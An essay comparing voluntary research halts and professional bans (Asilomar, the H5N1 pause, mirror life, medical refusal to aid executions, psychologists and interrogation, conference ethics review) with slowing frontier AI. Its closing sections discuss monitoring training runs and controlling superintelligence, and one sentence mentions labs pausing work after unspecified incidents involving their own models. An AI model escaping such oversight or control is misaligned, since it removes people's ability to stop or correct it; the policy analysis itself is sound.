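They asked only for caution in joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

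The halt lasted about seven months. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but everyone observed it. David Baltimore, who had signed the letter, set aside some of his polio research. Roy Curtiss had not signed it, but he stopped experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

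### Asilomar and the American guidelines

In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume the halted research. They soon got stuck because nobody could estimate the risks without doing the experiments. Watson now wanted to end the halt without strict rules, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

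Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, argued for biological containment. Researchers would use bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be personally liable for accidents. The organisers stayed up drafting a statement, and the next day only four or five people voted against it. One of them, Cohen, said he could not support something without seeing the wording.

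The final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at work. At the highest, they needed airlocks, showers and weakened organisms that had been rigorously tested. Some experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

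The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting. Its full guidelines, issued in the summer of 1976, set four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). At EK2, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who disobeyed. By early 1978 Berg had counted more than 250 studies with no sign of harm, and the NIH began to relax the rules at the end of that year.

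### Whether Asilomar was about safety or self-regulation

Critics said at the time that the biologists wanted to keep control of decisions about their work. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, sent the meeting an open letter. The signers, some of them molecular biologists, did not believe the profession could wisely regulate the technique alone, and wanted the halt to continue until the public had a say. The meeting never formally discussed the letter. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers there, told participants that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society.

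There is good evidence for the charge. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH when it issued the guidelines and was not hostile to the scientists, writes that after hearing the lawyers, the scientists "stiffened their resolve to close ranks" and show that they could finish what they had begun. They also fought outside control afterwards. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month moratorium in 1976, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills, including one to create a licensing commission with a majority of non-scientists. Berg travelled the country to argue against such measures, and none of the 16 bills passed. The governor of New York vetoed a restrictive bill after intense lobbying by Norton Zinder, another signer of the 1974 letter, and other biologists, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

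The charge is weaker, though, as an explanation of the halt itself. Scientists who only wanted to avoid oversight would have done better to keep quiet, since their letter and the meeting drew the attention that led to the bills. Watson regretted signing partly for this reason, and later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". It seems more likely that the biologists stopped because they were worried, and that their wish for independence then shaped who decided when to start again. A serious objection remains, which appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977): "Those at risk must be involved in making the choice." It would apply equally to a few AI companies agreeing among themselves on how fast to go.

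### The bird flu pause of 2012

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That year Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a model for human flu. Fouchier's group found that between five and nine mutations were enough. He called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts. A US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that terrorists could use.

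On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on any experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Fouchier acknowledged he was worried governments might step in. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said. A self-protective motive is therefore easier to show here than in 1974. The researchers had also already done the most controversial experiments, and the pause did not cover publication. The advisory board changed its mind in March, and both papers had appeared in full by June.

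The pause eventually lasted a year. The signers seem to have kept to it, and the US agencies that funded such work promised to do the same. In October 2012 Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that experienced professionals had already reviewed the safety of the work. Forty scientists declared the pause over in January 2013, although the United States and Japan had not finished their reviews. Within weeks Fouchier could restart the part of his research that the NIH did not fund, but Kawaoka had to wait for American rules.

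Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision to end the H5N1 moratorium "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. He also complained that handpicked panels, including scientists and funders with a stake in the work, had dominated the year's official meetings, as CIDRAP News reported in *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). *Nature* also wrote in an editorial that an independent assessment was still missing.

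In February 2013 the US health department introduced a special review for proposals to make H5N1 more transmissible. Researchers had to show, among other things, that such a virus could evolve naturally and that no safer method would answer the same question. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, considers the condition about natural evolution the most important. A laboratory that makes a virus that would never arise in nature creates the threat it means to study. After several accidents at government laboratories in 2014, the White House stopped funding a wider range of such experiments for about three years, until it had a new policy. These rules apply only to government-funded research.

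### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth generally uses only one form of each. The sugars in DNA are right-handed, and the amino acids in proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. It should work much like an ordinary bacterium, but antibodies, antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria depend on fitting particular molecules and might not fit those of a mirror cell. The bacterium could then spread through people, animals, crops and soil with little to stop it.

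Nobody has built a mirror organism. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it could become possible in ten to 30 years. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate the cost at between $500 million and $1 billion. In December 2024, Smith and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology.

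This halt has no end date, and scientists are asked to give up a goal rather than interrupt experiments. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019, but no group is known to be pursuing one now (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). According to the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), however, early work towards mirror bacteria has begun. The two sources probably differ on what counts as work towards mirror life, because chemists still make mirror molecules, including enzymes that copy mirror DNA or RNA.

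It is hard to decide where research on mirror molecules should stop, because mirror proteins seem to last longer in the body than ordinary ones and could make good drugs. According to the science advice note *Mirror life*, experts at a British government meeting in January 2025 wanted to separate research on single molecules from research on anything that can reproduce itself. This distinction is easy to understand and allows useful chemistry to continue. But if laboratories may do everything except the last step, someone reckless will eventually need to do much less work to make a mirror organism.

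Official bodies have mostly supported the warning. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety endorsed the main findings of the scientists' analysis in 2025. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded that mirror life could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity, and an international working group is now drafting policies to prevent it. But one scientist who spoke to Cara for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) took the threat "not at all" seriously, because nobody has come close to making such an organism. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, pointed out that nobody knows whether one would be viable.

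### How frontier AI compares

A voluntary halt is easier to keep when few laboratories can do the work. AI meets this condition at least as well as biology did, because few laboratories can train a frontier model. The proposed AI walkout listed just seven companies, whereas Watson thought recombinant DNA "needed only a child's mind to master". But a biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium would have gained a few months' lead on a paper, while an AI company that carried on alone might expect to gain most of the market. Having few laboratories therefore helps less in AI.

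It is harder to say exactly what AI researchers would stop doing. A biologist could read the 1974 letter and know whether it covered a planned experiment. The flu researchers had to predict whether an experiment would make a virus more transmissible, and Epstein describes how the vague term "gain-of-function" then complicated American policy for a decade. AI developers can count the arithmetic operations in a training run, so a halt on runs above a certain size would be about as clear as the 1974 letter. But it might fail to prevent the danger, because better methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing. A halt on using AI to improve AI would address the danger more directly but would be much vaguer, since Claude already does part of nearly all of Anthropic's research.

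The comparison with AI labs is weakest on public funding. Scientists under the early NIH rules knew that the NIH could cut off their grants, though Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, take those rules as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. Frontier labs rely on investment and sales, which puts them in the same position as the privately funded virologists whom American policy has never covered. A government that wanted to enforce a halt at these labs would need a new law.

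Biologists also stopped just before there was much money to lose. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, the year after Asilomar, and its share price doubled when it went public in 1980. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* describes molecular biologists briefing Wall Street and universities applying for patents while the argument over regulation continued. A halt would probably have been much harder to arrange by then. Large sums have been at stake in AI for years, and Anthropic alone now has revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee.

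Pioneers led all three halts, and the situation in AI is partly comparable. Mertz and Pollack were young and little known when they raised the alarm about SV40, and it took someone of Berg's standing to turn their worry into a worldwide pause. Some eminent AI scientists are just as worried, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier". But Berg and his colleagues promised to defer their own experiments and then asked others to join them, while the AI scientists asked the government to help make slowing down possible. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, but they did so after incidents involving their own models, not as part of a field-wide halt.

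Biologists in 1975 also had a way to resume their research without taking the risk, once they could work with bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. AI researchers have no equivalent for superintelligence, so a halt until they could control it might last decades, and few people at a frontier lab would agree to that lightly. Biologists accepted an open-ended halt on mirror life when it was at least ten years away and seemed to offer little that ordinary biology could not. AI researchers could perhaps have given up superintelligence as easily 20 years ago, when hardly anyone was paid to build it.

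## Medical bans on taking part in executions and torture

For about half a century, leading medical associations have told doctors not to help with torture or executions, even when the law permits it. These rules are permanent, whereas the biologists who paused their research in 1974 and 2012 expected to resume it. A state board can also take away the licence a doctor needs to work, a penalty that physicists and biologists did not face. But no American doctor is known to have lost a licence for helping at an execution, and states still find doctors who will do it.

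### What the bans cover

The American Medical Association (AMA) first issued its rule on executions in 1980, according to American Medical News (2004). Oklahoma had adopted lethal injection in 1977, and Texas first used it in 1982. The current text, the AMA's *Capital punishment*, lets doctors hold their own opinions on the death penalty but bars them from any act that would directly cause a prisoner's death, and from helping or supervising anyone else in causing it. For lethal injections, the ban covers choosing the injection site, starting the intravenous line, prescribing or preparing the drugs, testing the equipment and advising the people who use it.

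Several of the acts that the code allows are very similar to acts that it bars:

| Barred | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Attending an execution as a physician | Witnessing one in a wholly nonprofessional capacity |
| Giving tranquillisers as part of the procedure | Giving them beforehand to relieve acute suffering, if the prisoner asks |
| Monitoring vital signs, even remotely | Certifying death after someone else has declared it |
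| Treating a mentally incompetent prisoner so that the state can execute him | Treating such a prisoner to relieve extreme suffering |

Whether an act is permitted usually depends on whether the doctor is caring for the prisoner or helping to carry out the execution. Even monitoring can help carry it out, because a doctor who finds a heartbeat has in effect told the executioners to continue.

The international rule on torture is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Tokyo* (1975). The association was founded in 1947, according to its page on the declaration, shortly after the Nuremberg trials exposed what doctors had done in Nazi concentration camps. The declaration defines torture as the deliberate, systematic or wanton infliction of physical or mental suffering, for instance to force a confession. It bars doctors from taking part in torture, being present while it happens, or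 providing "premises, instruments, substances or knowledge" for it. It also bars them from force-feeding a hunger striker who understands the consequences of refusing food.

In the mid-2000s the World Medical Association clarified that doctors should not let their medical knowledge help any interrogation, legal or illegal, even if it involves no torture. The association's declaration also requires doctors to report abuses, and promises support to those who face reprisals for refusing and to their families.

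### Why the bans apply to lawful acts

*Lethal Injection and Physicians*, an article on the conflict between state law and medical ethics, argues against doctors helping with executions, even when a court has authorised them and helping is legal. Medicine exists to help people and not to harm them, it says, while an execution harms the prisoner and brings no benefit to offset the harm. States sometimes reply that an execution is not a medical procedure, but the article holds that medical ethics bind doctors whenever they use medical knowledge and skills.

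The American Medical Association's *AMA to Supreme Court* describes a brief to the US Supreme Court in which the association also cited the Hippocratic Oath, which had doctors swear not to give anyone a lethal drug. The oath is weaker support than it seems, since some jurisdictions now let doctors help dying patients end their lives, and many doctors approve. But those patients ask for the drug, unlike most condemned prisoners.

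The brief also argues, without relying on an oath, that a medical-looking execution is a "charade" that devalues life and makes it easier to end. In *What to know about execution methods in the U.S* (Boone, 2026), the law professor Deborah Denno says that lethal injection resembles what people would expect to see in a hospital, and that this is "a really good marketing tool for the public". Scientists who refused Star Wars funding made much the same point, saying their participation would make the programme more acceptable.

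### Two anaesthesiologists withdraw in California

In February 2006 California was about to execute Michael Morales with a sedative, a drug that paralyses the muscles and a drug that stops the heart. If the sedative failed, he might feel the other two drugs without being able to move. His lawyers cited state records suggesting that at least six earlier prisoners might have been conscious. Judge Jeremy Fogel told the state to either change the drugs or have medical experts verify that Morales was unconscious, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty years since the last scheduled execution in California*. The state hired two anaesthesiologists.

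The anesthesiologists withdrew hours before Morales's execution, saying that "what is being asked of us now is ethically unacceptable". Human Rights Watch reports that an appeals court had added a requirement that they personally give more medication if Morales woke or was in pain. American Medical News (2006) attributes the withdrawal instead to the requirements of Judge Fogel's order. In both accounts, they had agreed to something like observing and then learned they would have to help.

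The state could not find replacements. It could still have used a massive dose of the sedative alone but refused, and a spokesman said this would take too long. California has not scheduled an execution since, although the governor's 2019 moratorium explains the more recent years better than the two withdrawals.

The two doctors were anonymous, and nothing suggests that anyone had threatened their licences. Their refusal mattered so much because a court had made the execution depend on medical experts and the state had only hours to find others. By contrast, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the company had no legal duty to replace him before it trained another model.

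### North Carolina's medical board and the courts

The AMA can expel members, but most American doctors do not belong to it. State medical boards hold the power to take away a licence, but *The Role of State Medical Boards In Regulating Physician Participation In Executions* (2009) concludes that their role is quite limited in most states with the death penalty.

In January 2007, North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who did more at an execution than attend, such as monitoring vital signs or starting an intravenous line. It allowed attendance because state law required a doctor to be present. Three weeks later, the state approved a procedure that doctors could not follow without breaking the board's rule, because it required a doctor to monitor the prisoner's body and tell the warden whether there were signs of undue pain.

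The threat of discipline worked for a few weeks. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board*, the state told a court in March that it could not execute Allen Holman on the planned date because no doctor would risk discipline, and the court cancelled the execution. On the same day, the prison service sued the board. A judge blocked the policy that September, and the state's Supreme Court ruled against the board in May 2009 by four votes to three. According to American Medical News' *N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions* (2009), the majority reasoned that legislators who required a doctor to attend must have expected the doctor to perform some professional task there. The board's policy was the only one of its kind in the country, and Denno expected the ruling to discourage others.

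Legislators then reinforced the board's defeat. Under state law, as published by the North Carolina General Assembly, helping with an execution is now not considered the practice of medicine. A rule restated in a 2025 bill before the General Assembly prevents any state board from disciplining doctors, nurses or pharmacists for such help.

North Carolina has not executed anyone since August 2006, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to the board. The Assembly traces the pause to the board's policy, while the Clearinghouse attributes it to unrelated reasons. There were also long disputes about execution drugs and racial bias in death sentences. The board probably helped start the pause, but its policy cannot explain why the pause has continued for 17 years after the court's decision.

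Specialist certification offers another way to enforce the ban. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology announced that it could revoke the certificates of members who took part in lethal injections. An anaesthesiologist can legally practise without a certificate, but many hospitals require one, so losing it could badly damage a career. A state legislature also has less direct control over a private board than over one it created. There seems to be no public case of the board revoking a certificate for this reason, though, and the threat matters little to a retired doctor or one in another specialty.

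### Willing doctors and hidden names

For *Physicians' Willingness To Participate in the Process of Lethal Injection*, Farber, Aboff and colleagues (2001) asked 1,000 randomly chosen American doctors in a survey whether they would carry out ten acts connected with executions, eight of which the American Medical Association barred. Among those who answered, 41% said they would carry out at least one barred act, and 25% said five or more. Only 3% knew of any guidelines on the subject.

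According to Discover's *To help or at least to do no harm*, 413 doctors replied, so the 41% is about 170 people. Doctors who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply, and ticking a box is much easier than putting a needle into a prisoner. But even if everyone who didn't reply would have refused, about one in six of the doctors surveyed would still have been willing, and an execution needs only one or two.

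The doctors in the survey were more willing to take part if they felt a duty to society or approved of the death penalty. *Physician Participation in Executions* (Emanuel and Bienen, 2001), an editorial on the survey, reports that a sense of obligation as a citizen was the most common reason for being willing. Better publicity for the rule might persuade some of these doctors, but others would probably still put their duty as citizens first.

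Emanuel and Bienen wanted states to stop hiding the identities of doctors who take part in executions. Colleagues cannot disapprove of an anonymous doctor, and a licensing board cannot easily investigate one. Many states have done the opposite. A 2013 Georgia law made the identities of participants a state secret. In Missouri, a surgeon who supervised executions testified anonymously in 2006 that he was dyslexic and sometimes mixed up numbers, and it emerged that he had been giving prisoners less anaesthetic than the state had claimed. After a newspaper named him, legislators barred licensing boards from punishing members of execution teams and let those members sue anyone who knowingly revealed their identities.

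Getting a medical board to act can be difficult even when a doctor's name is public. Georgia doctors asked their state's board to discipline colleagues who had helped at executions, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that they had no standing to complain.

### Executions in 2025 and 2026

The AMA's ban has not stopped lethal injection. According to NPR's *After failed execution, health workers say Tennessee's method flouts medical ethics* (2026), 17 states have executed 170 people since the start of 2020, and lethal injection is still the main method. Two failures in Tennessee in 2026 drew attention to the medical workers who take part.

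On 21 May an execution team quickly got one intravenous line into Tony Carruthers but spent more than an hour trying to insert the backup line that the procedure required. Mark Fowler, a contract doctor for the prison system, then tried to insert a central line, a tube into a large vein in the chest. He had testified that he had not done this for 12 years and had not known it might be among his duties. Governor Bill Lee called off the execution.

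Fowler told NPR that the doctor "does not participate in the execution" and only declares the prisoner dead. Under the AMA's code, inserting an intravenous line and being the first to declare death both count as taking part. More than 40 Tennessee doctors and nurses asked Lee to remove health workers from the procedure. ABC News' *Complaint accuses doctor involved in failed Tennessee execution of violating ethics* (2026) reports that Carruthers' sister filed a complaint against Fowler in July. The state keeps such complaints confidential unless it files formal charges, so the public cannot tell whether anyone is investigating.

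On 30 September Tennessee gave Christa Pike two doses of a lethal drug, and she survived. Her lawyers had warned that a blood disorder and small veins would make an injection painful and ineffective, and had asked the state to hang her instead (Sweeney, *Witnessing the Failed Execution of Christa Pike*, 2026). Governor Bill Lee suspended lethal injections for the rest of the year and ordered an outside investigation (Associated Press, *What to know about Christa Pike and her failed lethal injection execution*, 2026). Tennessee was already using the fourth version of its procedure in two decades (CBS News, *Botched executions came after multiple changes to Tennessee's lethal injection protocol*, 2026).

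Some states are turning to methods that need less medical skill. Idaho made the firing squad its main method after a failed injection in 2024, and the US Justice Department adopted it as a permitted method in April 2026. In North Carolina, a 2015 law let nurses, physician's assistants and emergency medical workers take the doctor's place, according to UNC Media Hub's *HB 307 charts new path in N.C.'s complicated history of criminal justice*. Lethal injection was the only method the state allowed until a new law in 2025, according to *Rushed to Judgment* (2026). Matthew Robinson, who researches capital punishment, said in Elon News Network's *Iryna's Law may spark return of death penalty in NC* (2025) that a firing squad or electrocution would remove the need for doctors, which "eliminates that hold up".

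### Whether prisoners suffer more without doctors

Some doctors who have helped at executions say that they were preventing needless pain. The state will kill the prisoner anyway, they argue, and a skilled anaesthesiologist can find a vein quickly and notice if the sedative has failed. On this view, a medical association that keeps skilled doctors away causes prisoners to suffer in order to protect its reputation.

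According to the Tennessee letter, problems are predictable when a state must rely on health workers who will set aside their ethics. John Greer, a retired haematologist, could not imagine anyone who routinely inserted central lines agreeing to do so at an execution. His view supports the letter's demand but also the objection, because the ban is part of why skilled doctors stay away. The evidence about skill is also disputed. Ervin Yen, a retired anaesthesiologist who has witnessed many executions, said that Fowler's years without practice did not necessarily disqualify him.

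A better reply is that doctors can affect how many executions there are as well as how painful each one is. If their help makes lethal injection look humane and helps it survive legal challenges, more prisoners may be executed. When the two anaesthesiologists refused in California, Morales was not executed. But if a state responds to refusals by hiring someone less competent or choosing a firing squad, the next prisoner may suffer more. Lawyers in South Carolina say a man shot in 2025 was probably in extreme pain for up to a minute because the bullets struck too low.

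The AMA's position doesn't depend on winning this argument, since the AMA holds that doctors should not use their skills to help kill a prisoner even if they could make the death gentler. Bernard Williams's chemist, George, could have given a similar answer about weapons research. But those who care only about results would need to know how a particular state would respond, and states' responses have varied a great deal.

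### Psychologists and interrogation

The American Psychological Association took a different course from the medical associations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the psychologists James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen designed the CIA's harsh interrogation programme, which included waterboarding. Other psychologists advised military interrogators at Guantánamo Bay. In 2002 the association revised its ethics code to let psychologists follow the law if they could not resolve a conflict between it and the code. In 2005 a task force, most of whose voting members had military or intelligence ties, concluded that psychologists could ethically advise interrogators within limits.

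In 2006 the American Medical Association and the American Psychiatric Association both told their members not to take part directly in interrogations. This made psychiatrists harder to employ as advisers, but the Pentagon then said it would try to use psychologists instead.

Psychologists who objected won a vote of the American Psychological Association's members in 2008, with 59% voting to keep psychologists out of places that held people in violation of international law, unless they worked for the detainees or an independent human rights group. The vote had little practical effect. In 2014 the association hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate. His report, published in July 2015, found that association officials had colluded with Pentagon officials to keep the ethical guidelines loose, largely to win favour with the Pentagon, which employed many psychologists. Several people whom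 Hoffman criticised disputed his findings and sued for defamation.

That August, the association's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. By the end of the year the military had withdrawn them from that work at Guantánamo. Many states use the association's code in their licensing rules, so military psychologists who ignored the ban could have lost their licences.

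This is better evidence for a professional ban than anything in the history of executions, but the association stopped its members from helping only after their help had become much less important to the government. President Obama had ended the CIA programme in 2009, and by 2015 few people at Guantánamo still faced serious interrogation. Licensing also did little about the psychologists most responsible. A complaint about Mitchell to the Texas licensing board failed in 2011.

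### What AI would need to copy

Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, and AI researchers swear no shared oath, but they do have voluntary codes. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computing professionals, revised its code in 2018. Under the code, members should avoid harm, and should either frequently reassess a system whose future risks they cannot reliably predict or not deploy it. This could apply to releasing an uncontrolled superintelligence, though a lab could still build one and use it internally while promising to reassess it.

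The association can expel members who break the code, but researchers at frontier labs can keep their jobs without belonging to it. The code may not even influence people who have just read it. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 168 students and professional developers a series of ethical problems. Participants who were told to consider the code made much the same decisions as those who were not.

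Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, but the Association for Computing Machinery opposed licensing the following year as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. Only 81 people took a national licensing examination between 2013 and 2019, and the organisers then withdrew it. Few engineers had a reason to get a licence because employers did not require one.

A compulsory licence for people who train the largest models would give a board real power over them, but the government would grant that power and could take it back, as North Carolina's legislators did. A government that wanted its companies to build superintelligence could protect their researchers from discipline, while one that wanted to prevent superintelligence could ban it directly. Licensing would matter most if the government were undecided and willing to leave the decision to the profession. Conference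 rules could partly substitute for a licence by stopping researchers from publishing, but they could not stop them from getting a job.

The profession would also have to decide what to forbid. This would be harder than it was for doctors, because many AI researchers doubt that superintelligence would be dangerous, while nobody disputes that an execution kills the prisoner. The AMA avoided a quarrel about capital punishment by ruling only on what doctors may do. AI researchers could similarly leave open whether superintelligence is desirable and forbid members to help train a superintelligent system without a reliable way to stop it. They would still disagree about which models the rule covered, and a computing society whose members mostly worked for AI companies might be tempted to word the rule loosely, as the psychologists' leaders did with interrogation.

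Safety researchers would be the hardest case. The AMA bars doctors from monitoring a prisoner during an execution, even to prevent pain, because monitoring helps the execution go ahead. If AI researchers copied this rule, nobody could monitor a forbidden training run either. Defenders of safety work at the labs would object that a monitor might notice something dangerous and stop the run. A reasonable compromise would be to allow monitoring only by people with the authority to stop the run, since monitors without that authority would mostly be making it look responsible.

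The Morales case suggests an approach that could work without licensing every researcher. A law could bar a lab from training a powerful model until independent experts had approved the plan for stopping it. If enough qualified experts refused, the lab would have to change the plan or wait. The lab would look for more willing experts, as prisons do, so the law would also need to set standards for the experts' competence and require their names to be published.

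## Ethics review and impact statements at machine learning conferences

Machine learning has no licensing board to discipline researchers, but most of them need to publish, which gives a few leading conferences some influence over them. Since 2020 the best-known of these conferences has required authors to consider the harm their work might do. Its organisers have rejected very few papers on those grounds. Reviewers mostly look for harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, and loss of control hardly features in the rules.

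### Why conferences matter

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals. The most prestigious are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations). A few papers at these conferences can help a student get a job at a frontier lab or a young professor get tenure.

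At NeurIPS, authors submit anonymous papers of up to nine pages. Several reviewers, many of whom have also submitted papers, score and criticise each one. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the replies, and an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, decides with a more senior colleague whether to accept. In 2025 the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, about a quarter. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) says that growth has reshaped how the conference operates. Because the conference rejects most papers, authors have a strong reason to do what reviewers want, which makes a conference a plausible place to enforce a norm.

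### The impact statements of 2020

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, positive and negative. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) that the instructions were confusing. NeurIPS told authors on one page that it could not reject a paper solely because of the statement, and on another that it might reject papers for ethical reasons.

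Reviewers for the conference could flag a paper that worried them, and if its technical reviews were strong, the organisers sent it to a separate pool of ethics reviewers. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes the results. Thirteen papers went to the ethics reviewers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset.

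Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long. In about 10% of papers, authors effectively opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable". They did so in a quarter of theory papers, which NeurIPS had allowed. Authors used words for positive effects more often than words for negative ones, although word counts are a crude measure. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement.

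Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen statements and sorted the impacts they mentioned into eleven types. Bias appeared in 24% of statements, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and effects on jobs in 6%. Loss of control is not among the eleven types, which is understandable because the models of 2020 could barely hold a conversation. Some authors wrote that their method only improved on existing ones and was therefore unlikely to make misuse easier. This reasoning is close to the argument that someone else will build it anyway, and almost any paper in the field could include it.

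The longest statement that year, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some contributors had worked mainly on that analysis. The paper won a best paper award. After publishing this analysis, OpenAI went on to build far more powerful models.

### From statement to checklist

In 2021, after authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact statement with a mandatory checklist on responsible research. It included a question about whether they had discussed any negative effects on society. Authors could put that discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit and left less space for their results.

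In 2021, NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, regardless of its chance of acceptance. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The organisers accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, and the authors met them all. They rejected one paper because its authors could not have fixed the problems in time. Bengio and colleagues, who ran the process, described its purpose as "educational, not prohibitive".

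Whether a paper received a flag depended heavily on who read it. In an experiment, two committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists, which is still more than the 0.6 or so expected by chance. For about a quarter of the papers that two ethics specialists read, the specialists disagreed about whether there was any ethical issue.

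Reviewers at NeurIPS 2023 flagged 502 of 13,321 papers (3.8%) for ethics review, down from 4.4% the year before (NeurIPS, 2023). The ethics chairs took the drop as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the drop could equally mean that reviewers were flagging less carefully. In the main track, the most common concern was discrimination, bias and fairness, with 122 flags.

The 2026 rules are similar. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers, ethics reviewers advise but cannot reject a paper. Only the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject one on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. Authors must still complete the checklist, but answering "no" is usually not a reason for rejection. Reviewers are supposed to reward authors for being frank about possible harm, which is sensible, because authors who expected a penalty would keep quiet.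 In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process" and says it has in the past invited authors to revise and resubmit papers rejected on ethical grounds.

Computer security conferences are stricter than machine learning conferences. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences and found that all six can reject a paper for breaking their ethics rules. One of them, USENIX, requires authors to identify who might be affected, weigh benefits against harms and describe what they did to reduce the harms. Security researchers have had to think about such harms for longer, because a paper that explains how to break into a system can help criminals as soon as it is published.

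### What authors do after a flag

If ethics review works by educating authors, they should change their research after a flag even when nobody forces them to. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested this at ICLR, which publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Flags there rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew substantially. The researchers searched for later public versions of flagged papers that had been withdrawn or rejected, and found 446. They compared the two versions of each paper to see whether and how the part that worried the reviewer had changed.

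In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing relevant. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph about limitations. Only 76, or 17%, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing information that identified people or adding a safety test. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. One author told the researchers that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers".

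This is fairly strong evidence, but it leaves out two groups who may have responded better. Researchers whose papers were accepted may have made the changes reviewers wanted, and others may have abandoned a project because of a flag. The flags are also so unreliable that some researchers were right to ignore them. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review a project's ethics before researchers collect data and run experiments.

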